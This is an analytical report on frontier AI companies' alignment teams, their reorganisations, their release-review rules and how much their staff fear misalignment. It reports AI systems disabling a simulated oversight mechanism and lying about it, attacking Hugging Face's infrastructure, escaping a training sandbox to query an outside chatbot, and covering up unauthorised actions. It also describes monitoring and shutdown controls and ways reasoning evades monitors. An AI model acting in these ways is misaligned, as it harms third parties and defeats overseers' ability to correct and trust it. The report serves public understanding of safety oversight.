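# Alignment teams inside frontier AI companies, and whether their staff share a concern about misalignment

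## What the claim of shared concern says, and whom it is about

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies employ alignment teams that look for ways to make models behave as intended, including models more capable than today's. In September 2026 some of these researchers said publicly that fear of the technology is common across the industry. Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research at Anthropic, wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". He added that this could happen within a few years and that senior employees are generally the most concerned. Marks and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, were backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, according to Axios' *Anthropic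 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

All three worked at Anthropic, but they were also describing people at rival companies. More precisely, the claim is that staff across frontier developers regard misalignment as a serious catastrophic risk. Outsiders can try to test this once they know what the terms mean and which staff it covers.

### Misalignment, loss of control and catastrophe

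An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Ordinary errors, such as getting a sum wrong or citing a court case that never existed, are failures of reliability, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, treats separately. In one of the report's examples of misaligned behaviour, researchers running a laboratory test told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what it had done. Because the instruction invited ruthlessness, the test shows what a model can do under pressure but is weak evidence of how often it would. By September 2026 there were also cases outside the laboratory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes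 unsanctioned real-world actions by models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The scenarios it considers most worrying require systems with capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the access to do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts cases in which people passively cede control. Misalignment is therefore only one route to loss of control, although *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that the literature often closely links the two and leaves "control" undefined.

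Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition of loss of control and found none. They propose three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as human extinction would be. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a deviation, while Marks and Hubinger are talking about the strict kind.

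Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of control. Misalignment is only one source of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad paths that experts worry about: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's help, the harm comes from the terrorist's aims, not from misalignment. A researcher who mainly fears that kind of misuse could fully agree with Marks's sentence about extinction without being especially worried about misalignment. Marks clearly does mean misalignment, given the statement in the same thread that developers have methods to "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour but none that robustly aligns them. Other people's statements are often less clear about this.

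### What the teams do

Alignment research is mostly experimental machine learning. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists some typical projects: training language models to subvert the company's safety techniques and seeing how well they succeed, running experiments in which models debate one another, and writing scripts that produce test questions. These projects belong to several lines of research. Scalable oversight means keeping models helpful and honest once they surpass people in a field. AI control aims to keep systems harmless in unfamiliar or adversarial situations. In stress-testing, researchers create misaligned models, called model organisms, to learn how alignment failures arise. Alignment staff also assess new models before release.

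Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns inside a model correspond to which concepts or steps of reasoning. This is necessary because a language model is a huge collection of numbers adjusted by training, and no engineer decided what each number is for. Anthropic describes understanding a model's internal workings as a foundation for AI safety.

Dangerous-capability testers measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does this work for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI's team is called Preparedness. According to another job advertisement, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, the team monitors and predicts both the capabilities of frontier systems and their propensity to be misaligned. It also maintains the company's safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities trigger which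 safeguards.

Product safeguards staff deal with people who misuse the product now. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team's investigators detect suspicious activity, review what the user was doing, try to identify the user, ban the accounts and help improve the defences. Governance and policy staff spend much of their time working with people outside the company. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes their work as telling policymakers and civil society what the company sees at the frontier.

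These divisions are rough. The initial brief of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team included monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. According to *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI's Agent Safety team trains agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) to exercise sound judgement and stay aligned with what the user wants. This work could count as either alignment research or product work.

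The number of safety staff is a poor guide to how many employees are worried about misalignment. "Safety staff" includes many people whose jobs require no opinion about extinction. Someone who bans fraudulent accounts may worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or may never think about it. Some employees outside the safety teams are also worried. Coxon, for example, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from vast quantities of data.

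### Whose belief, which belief, and what follows

"AI developers" could refer to alignment teams, all technical staff, all employees, or executives. Concern is least surprising within alignment teams, because worry about the risk is a reason to take the job; Marks gives it as the reason for working at Anthropic. Their concern therefore reveals little about what other employees think. Executives matter because they decide on budgets and release dates, and Marks's remark about seniority suggests that they are more worried than their staff. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has expressed similar concern, writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Alignment researchers and executives could still be worried while most of the engineers and salespeople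 around them are not.

People's beliefs about the risk also vary. The weakest is that catastrophe is possible, and a stronger one is that its probability is at least 10%. Another is that the risk deserves priority over other work, which doesn't depend in any simple way on the probability a person assigns. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can consistently think it the most important problem in the world because of what is at stake, while someone who puts it at 20% may see nothing useful to do about it and carry on with product work.

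Specialists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of that risk from 40–50% to 5–8%. It also describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job believing that current alignment strategies will be enough. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was less reassured, telling Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Neither Dalrymple nor Garriga-Alonso was on a frontier developer's alignment team, but their views suggest that people who know the subject well are not all equally alarmed.

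People who agree about the danger also draw different conclusions from it. Marks favours more safety research inside the companies, while Pachocki favours a slowdown, through voluntary steps by the companies and binding rules for all of them. More than 1,300 lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter that asks the US government to support work on the tools a slowdown would need, according to the passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Coxon left the industry. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it operates under. Hubinger, who stayed, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. People who resign therefore do not necessarily estimate a higher risk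 than those who stay, and may instead disagree with them about whether work inside a company does any good.

Four groups, three beliefs and three conclusions make thirty-six possible claims, and a headline saying that AI developers think AI could kill everyone could mean any of them. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, but also described differences between the two companies. In remarks quoted by Nolan, Coxon said that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic grasp the danger but are caught up in a contest to be first. This is one person's impression of two large workplaces, but if it is right, the two workforces agree that catastrophe is possible, differ on how much weight it deserves, and behave in much the same way. A survey that asked only whether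 AI could cause extinction would then show no difference between the companies, while one that asked staff to rank the risk against their other priorities might show a large one.

### What "10%" means

Researchers often express how worried they are as a p(doom), a personal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though the notation makes it look like a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, puts his at 10–20% but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

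Two people who both say 10% may have different events in mind. Axios notes that some mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Extinction is the narrower event, since people could survive in a world that AI systems run. So 10% for extinction alone is a gloomier forecast than 10% for all these outcomes together.

They may also have different dates in mind. Hubinger's figure covers the next decade. Hinton's covers the next three decades, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, in which three of the five experts asked said that AI poses no existential risk. If Hinton's 10–20% were spread evenly over thirty years, it would be roughly 3.5–7% per decade, clearly below Hubinger's figure. There is no particular reason to think the risk is even, but the calculation shows that leaving out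 dates can hide a large difference between estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* repeats this figure without giving a date or defining the event.

Some forecasts are conditional. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misalignment can fall to 7% if there is political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. His forecast is very alarming, but it does not estimate how likely people are to do that.

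Insiders and outsiders may also interpret the same p(doom) differently. Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas most people would hear it as they would an aircraft maker's estimate of the chance of a crash. A p(doom) is therefore nearly useless for comparing staff across companies unless it is given with the event, the date and any conditions.

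### The kinds of evidence

Survey answers are sensitive to wording, and the best-known surveys cover machine learning researchers in general, not employees of frontier developers. In the 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, as Nolan recounts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI advances causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified humanity losing control of advanced AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more probable, so the difference must come from the questions or from who answered them. Familiarity also seems to matter, since in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned.

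Open letters can put names and employers on the record, but they are subject to a selection effect because signatories choose themselves and differ from people who don't sign. Signatories may also agree on a request for different reasons.

Individual testimony is more detailed but has the same distortion, and listeners have to judge the speaker's motives. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours incumbents.

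Company conduct is harder to fake when it costs money, but it is a poor guide to belief, because a company may pause a training run out of fear of either catastrophe or lawsuits. Auditors with inside access can check things that outsiders cannot, but only what the company agrees to show them. They mostly examine models and procedures, so they may learn little about what the staff believe.

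## Company statements and press reports on how OpenAI organises its safety work

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work many times. Between May 2024 and February 2026 it closed three teams that dealt with highly capable AI or its consequences. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under a research executive, and in August it denied a report that it had closed a fourth team. Reorganisations affect whether worried staff have a senior person to argue for them before a release and how easily outsiders can find those staff, but they don't measure how worried the staff are.

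### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

OpenAI created Superalignment in 2023 to find ways of controlling superintelligence, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who is now at Anthropic. Sutskever's rank gave the team direct representation in top management, but also made it depend heavily on him staying. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that Leike left the company within hours of Sutskever's departure in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Leike alleged that disagreements had reached a breaking point, according to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024).

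The best-known estimate of how many safety researchers left that year comes from one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April. He told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 were left by August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams that let them pursue similar projects, so some of the team's research continued after it disbanded.

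Kokotajlo based his estimate on memory and on contact with friends who still worked at OpenAI. Goldman's article names ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, which is most of the fourteen departures the estimate implies. The number who stayed is harder to check because it depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. If Kokotajlo overlooked ten people who stayed, the share that left falls from 47% to 35%. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record in reply but gave no alternative count. The estimate leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing products, so it does not mean that OpenAI lost half of its safety staff.

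### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which worked on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, after more than six years at the company, he announced that OpenAI was disbanding the team. According to Fortune (2024), the team's economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Brundage said the others were being "distributed among other teams" but did not say which ones.

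A month earlier OpenAI had set up another team with a similarly broad purpose, called Mission Alignment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. Platformer broke the story without naming its source, but OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to Ropek (2026) for *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*.

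Mission Alignment's closure is weak evidence of how much alignment research OpenAI was doing. Platformer describes the team as people promoting a mission across the company, which is a different job from finding technical methods for controlling superintelligence. OpenAI also still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, months after the team closed. Gizmodo, however, suggests that Mission Alignment was the successor to Superalignment. The names are similar, and OpenAI had described the newer team's work, in words that Ropek quotes, as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

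### Safety joins research in July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left to co-found another AI company. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the work covered model alignment, reward systems that score a model's behaviour against rules during training, and tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 Heidecke told colleagues that he was leaving.

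The departure followed a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. These changes are well documented, because Maxwell Zeff of WIRED drew on the memo and Chen gave WIRED a statement on the record. The claim that Glaese reports to Chen comes from a critical commentary called *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

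In the memo, Chen explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had folded its safety organisation into a structure under a research lead.

Several other people with safety or ethics roles left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Achiam, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. But OpenAI was also losing its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy in the run-up to an expected stock market flotation, so the turnover was less specific to safety than a list of safety departures alone would suggest. One unnamed source described the executive departures to Axios as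 an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, but it is unclear whether the source had the safety leaders in mind.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In 2023, Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, set up Preparedness, OpenAI's team for testing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gave him a different role in its research organisation the next summer, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team, and Tejal Patwardhan managed it day to day.

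Candela left the post in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare applications of AI, and announced the move on LinkedIn some weeks later. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and its politics, asked OpenAI what had happened to the team's work. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations, and that a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Agarwal, had taken over all the governance. So OpenAI had already spread Preparedness work across teams more than a year before the dispute of August 2026. It hired a new head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, in early 2026.

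In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. OpenAI called the change streamlining, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overall view.

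OpenAI replied the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the Financial Times account and added that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness. Engadget understood this to be the only change to the team, but gave no source for either claim. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin's article was updated on 18 August.

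The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, the work continues, with different people in charge of different kinds of risk. They disagree about whether these people still form a team. Both may be describing the same arrangement in the terms that suit them, since a group can keep its name after losing its own head and dividing its work by subject. According to OpenAI, Jain still oversees all of this work, but Jain is also responsible for the rest of safety, whereas Scandinaro was responsible only for Preparedness.

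According to CTech, the company defended the change as a deeper integration of safety into the development process, which sounds like more than a new job title or the removal of one manager. Staff lists from June and August showing each person's manager would probably settle whether more changed.

### How OpenAI reviews a model before release

OpenAI's published rules show who decides on a release more clearly than its team names do. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs such safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model requires, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety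 and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The group therefore has no veto under these rules, and neither did the head of Preparedness. Whether OpenAI keeps a separate Preparedness team affects who argues for caution, but the leadership makes the decision in both cases.

OpenAI added to these rules during 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act and may define catastrophic risk differently from the older Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of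 reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back release. The fullest press account is a Japanese article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

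During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated systems with no internet connection and monitors everything it produces. The company says it does this because alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm. This official statement is better evidence of the company's position than any one employee's post. It is also much weaker than Samuel Marks's claim about extinction, since a model can do harm without threatening anyone's survival.

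In the second stage, employees use the model for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before this stage begins, it tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, partly by replaying records of earlier work in Codex, its programming assistant. The model undergoes more tests before public release, including tests by outside organisations for the most capable models. OpenAI then publishes results in a report called a system card.

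The document also describes a central system for stopping research jobs, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An incident in September shows why OpenAI wanted one. A model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for more than two hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The new system should make stopping a job faster, but the 35 seconds do not include the time it takes someone to decide to stop it.

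Any OpenAI employee, regardless of team, can propose that the company disclose a safety incident to the public. If people disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

The table shows who holds the main roles, as far as public information goes. Most of the names date from July and August 2026.

| Role | Holder | Reports to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | Mark Chen, chief research officer | Chen's memo, via Zeff; the line to Chen is from *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* |
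| Head of safety | Saachi Jain (interim in July; OpenAI's August statement omits the word) | Glaese | Chen's memo; OpenAI's statement, via Constantin |
| Leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement | Not named in OpenAI's statement | Jain | OpenAI's statement, via Constantin |
| Head of Preparedness | No known successor to Dylan Scandinaro | Unclear | Engadget, without a named source |
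| Chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal in 2025; no known successor | The group advises OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's spokesperson, via Obsolete; OpenAI's framework |
| Chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, named in September 2024 | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Obsolete; 日本時事新聞 |

The most important gap is who chairs the Safety Advisory Group. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025 that Agarwal was making "all of the evaluation calls" about which mitigations were necessary. The post rotates every year, so Agarwal may have handed it over well before leaving the company in July 2026. The updated framework did not name the group's members either.

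### Separate teams or embedded ones

Critics of the July merger think that a safety team without an independent leader can't get its objections heard. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* bases this argument on the reporting line. The safety teams answer to Glaese, who answers to Chen, whose own memo describes the faster pace of training and release. If an evaluator wants three more weeks to test a model, the request goes up to an executive who also has a research schedule to keep. A head of safety outside the research organisation could take the disagreement to the chief executive or the board, while an embedded one has to persuade their own boss first. If the boss says no, people elsewhere in the company may never hear about it.

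OpenAI argues that people have more influence inside the process than outside it. Chen told WIRED that integration gives safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also reported. The argument has some merit, because a team that first sees a model after training can do little except object, at the point when objecting is hardest. Someone who works alongside the people training it can get them to change the training data or the reward months earlier. OpenAI also gave its safety teams to someone with a background in the subject, since Glaese was already head of alignment. Gizmodo's generous reading is that the industry is immature and the points where safety work is needed keep changing. It found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety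 procedures to release products faster.

The company's history does not clearly favour either arrangement. Superalignment had its own name and was led by a co-founder, but it lasted less than a year. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". Another former employee said that information about safety procedures was so restricted that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Both spoke anonymously about a period when OpenAI still had several separate safety teams. If they are right, having a separate team did not by itself give safety staff much power, and a leader's personal standing may have mattered more.

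The attack on Hugging Face is not evidence against the merger either, although some coverage puts the two side by side. OpenAI began treating the breach as a security incident on 5 July, and WIRED reported the merger on 10 July, so the failures happened under the old structure or when the new one was barely in place. OpenAI has tightened its controls considerably since then, with safety now inside research. That does not show the merger was a good decision, because almost any company would tighten its controls after its own models had broken into another firm's systems.

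Embedding may also affect what safety staff believe. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at OpenAI depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. Safety researchers scattered among colleagues trying to ship a model might gradually become less worried. They might also make those colleagues more worried, which would spread concern beyond the alignment team. Nobody has published the repeated staff surveys that would show which effect is larger.

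Embedded safety staff might seldom block a launch because they are effective and fix problems early, or because they have lost influence and stopped trying, so counting arguments over releases would not show which side is right. A record of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the leadership's decisions would help, especially if it included any delays that went ahead despite research managers' opposition. It would also help to know whether Jain can go to the board committee without Chen's or Glaese's agreement, and who could dismiss Jain.

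The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that this description was not very fair. A short final round of testing is alarming if it is the only testing, but it matters much less if safety staff have been working on the model since the start of training, as Chen says they should. A record of when safety staff first had access to each model, and of what the developers changed because of their findings, would show which is true.

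GPT-5.6 would be a good model to start with. According to Zeff, OpenAI released it the same week WIRED reported the merger, and said it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Somebody at the company knew about the problem, and the leadership released the model anyway. Safety staff may have judged the behaviour tolerable, or asked for a delay and been overruled. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on the release, if it made one, would show which happened.

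## Company statements and press reports on the other developers' teams

Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish a good deal about what their safety teams work on, but much less about whom those teams report to. Outsiders know little about the safety staff at Meta and xAI, and almost nothing about those at the leading Chinese developers.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Research* listed seven research teams on 1 December 2026. Alignment, Interpretability and the Frontier Red Team deal most directly with model safety. The other four are Economics, Engineering, Science and Societal Impacts.

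The alignment team works on the current product as well as on future models. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, some of the team's researchers develop the methods, environments and datasets that train Claude, the company's AI model, and try to give it a particular character. Others test whether models stay honest and harmless in many circumstances, and build safeguards around them. The testers see failures directly, but they also have some reason to think well of the training methods, because some of their teammates develop them.

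The Next Web and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* both reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger leads Alignment Science. Samuel Marks's group, Cognitive Oversight, is part of Alignment Science and looks for ways to supervise a model by examining its internal processing as well as its answers. Hubinger and Marks, the two current employees who backed Jacob Coxon, therefore work in the same department, and their agreement would count for more if one of them trained or sold models. Coxon is a more independent witness because he worked in pretraining.

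Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads its interpretability research, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (July 2026) lists Olah among the well-known signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the team's mission as speeding up coordination on AI safety by producing evidence of emerging risks and prototypes of defences. The team's researchers also explain technical findings to decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

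Mrinank Sharma headed the Safeguards Research Team until February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Sharma's resignation letter warned of a world in peril but gave no specific reason for leaving. No successor is publicly known.

Anthropic has published targets for some of its safeguards work. One target, set in February 2026, concerned misuse rather than misalignment. The company aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The method had to find them at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who earn rewards through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. It covered only the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the target on 6 October, almost three months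 early, with an automated system.

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whom Hubinger or Olah reports to. Under the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer that month. Alignment researchers supplied evidence for these decisions but had no veto, much like the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI.

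Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original 2023 policy relied on conditional promises to tighten safeguards as models became more capable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It also requires the company to publish roadmaps with concrete plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Alignment staff can point to these plans when they ask for time or money, and outsiders can see when the company drops a goal.

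Anthropic also has internal risk assessment teams. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to that of these teams.

### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that the interpretability team used to try to understand neural networks completely. Researchers would break a model into interpretable parts, then work out how the parts combine to produce behaviour. Over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

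One reason is that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, may be becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. More capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Interpretability researchers can instead inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works.

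Real incidents also created work for the team. Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needed to know why, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs alone may not reveal.

The older programme had also proved difficult. Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

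A research team doesn't lightly give up its main long-term project, so the update is better evidence of what its members think than a slogan on a recruitment page. It suggests that they think misaligned behaviour is already a problem and is becoming harder to observe. But someone could accept every reason Lindsey gives and still put the chance of human extinction below 1%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly. Disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features that people can try to name, played a large part in the change. The team tried them on various practical tasks and got mostly negative results, according to Shah and Farquhar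 (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. Both teams had found the older approach difficult, so their similar priorities are weak evidence that both had become more worried.

### What a securities filing adds

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a Form S-1, the registration statement a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, once a registration statement takes effect, investors who bought the shares can sue if it misstates a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important, or if an omission makes it misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the underwriting banks can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care. Anthropic's statement had not yet taken effect when the company announced it, and companies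 usually amend these statements before they take effect.

A registration statement carries a particular legal liability that blog posts and team pages don't, so it deserves more trust on the facts it covers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, though not on the directors whom the trust elects.

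Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An alignment researcher who objected to a release could not expect the trustees to rule on the objection, because their formal power is to choose the directors, who oversee the executives making the decision.

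An accurate filing can still leave out most of what an outsider would want to know about the alignment team. Few investors would consider it material whether Hubinger reports to Kaplan, for example. Statements of opinion are also harder to challenge than statements of fact. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis.

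According to Mowshowitz, who is himself very worried about AI, Anthropic's S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company is playing down the danger, and anyone can check his description against the filing. The State of AI explains the company's difficulty. Describing the risk as its staff do would give plaintiffs' lawyers a filed admission that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous, but underplaying the risk would leave its own head of alignment science on record contradicting the filing.

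The S-1's mild wording is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's executives are unworried, because careful lawyers might have written much the same text for a company whose executives were terrified. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is more ambitious. It measures the company's progress against five goals, the first of which is that "The technical problems of AI safety are solved".

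### Google DeepMind

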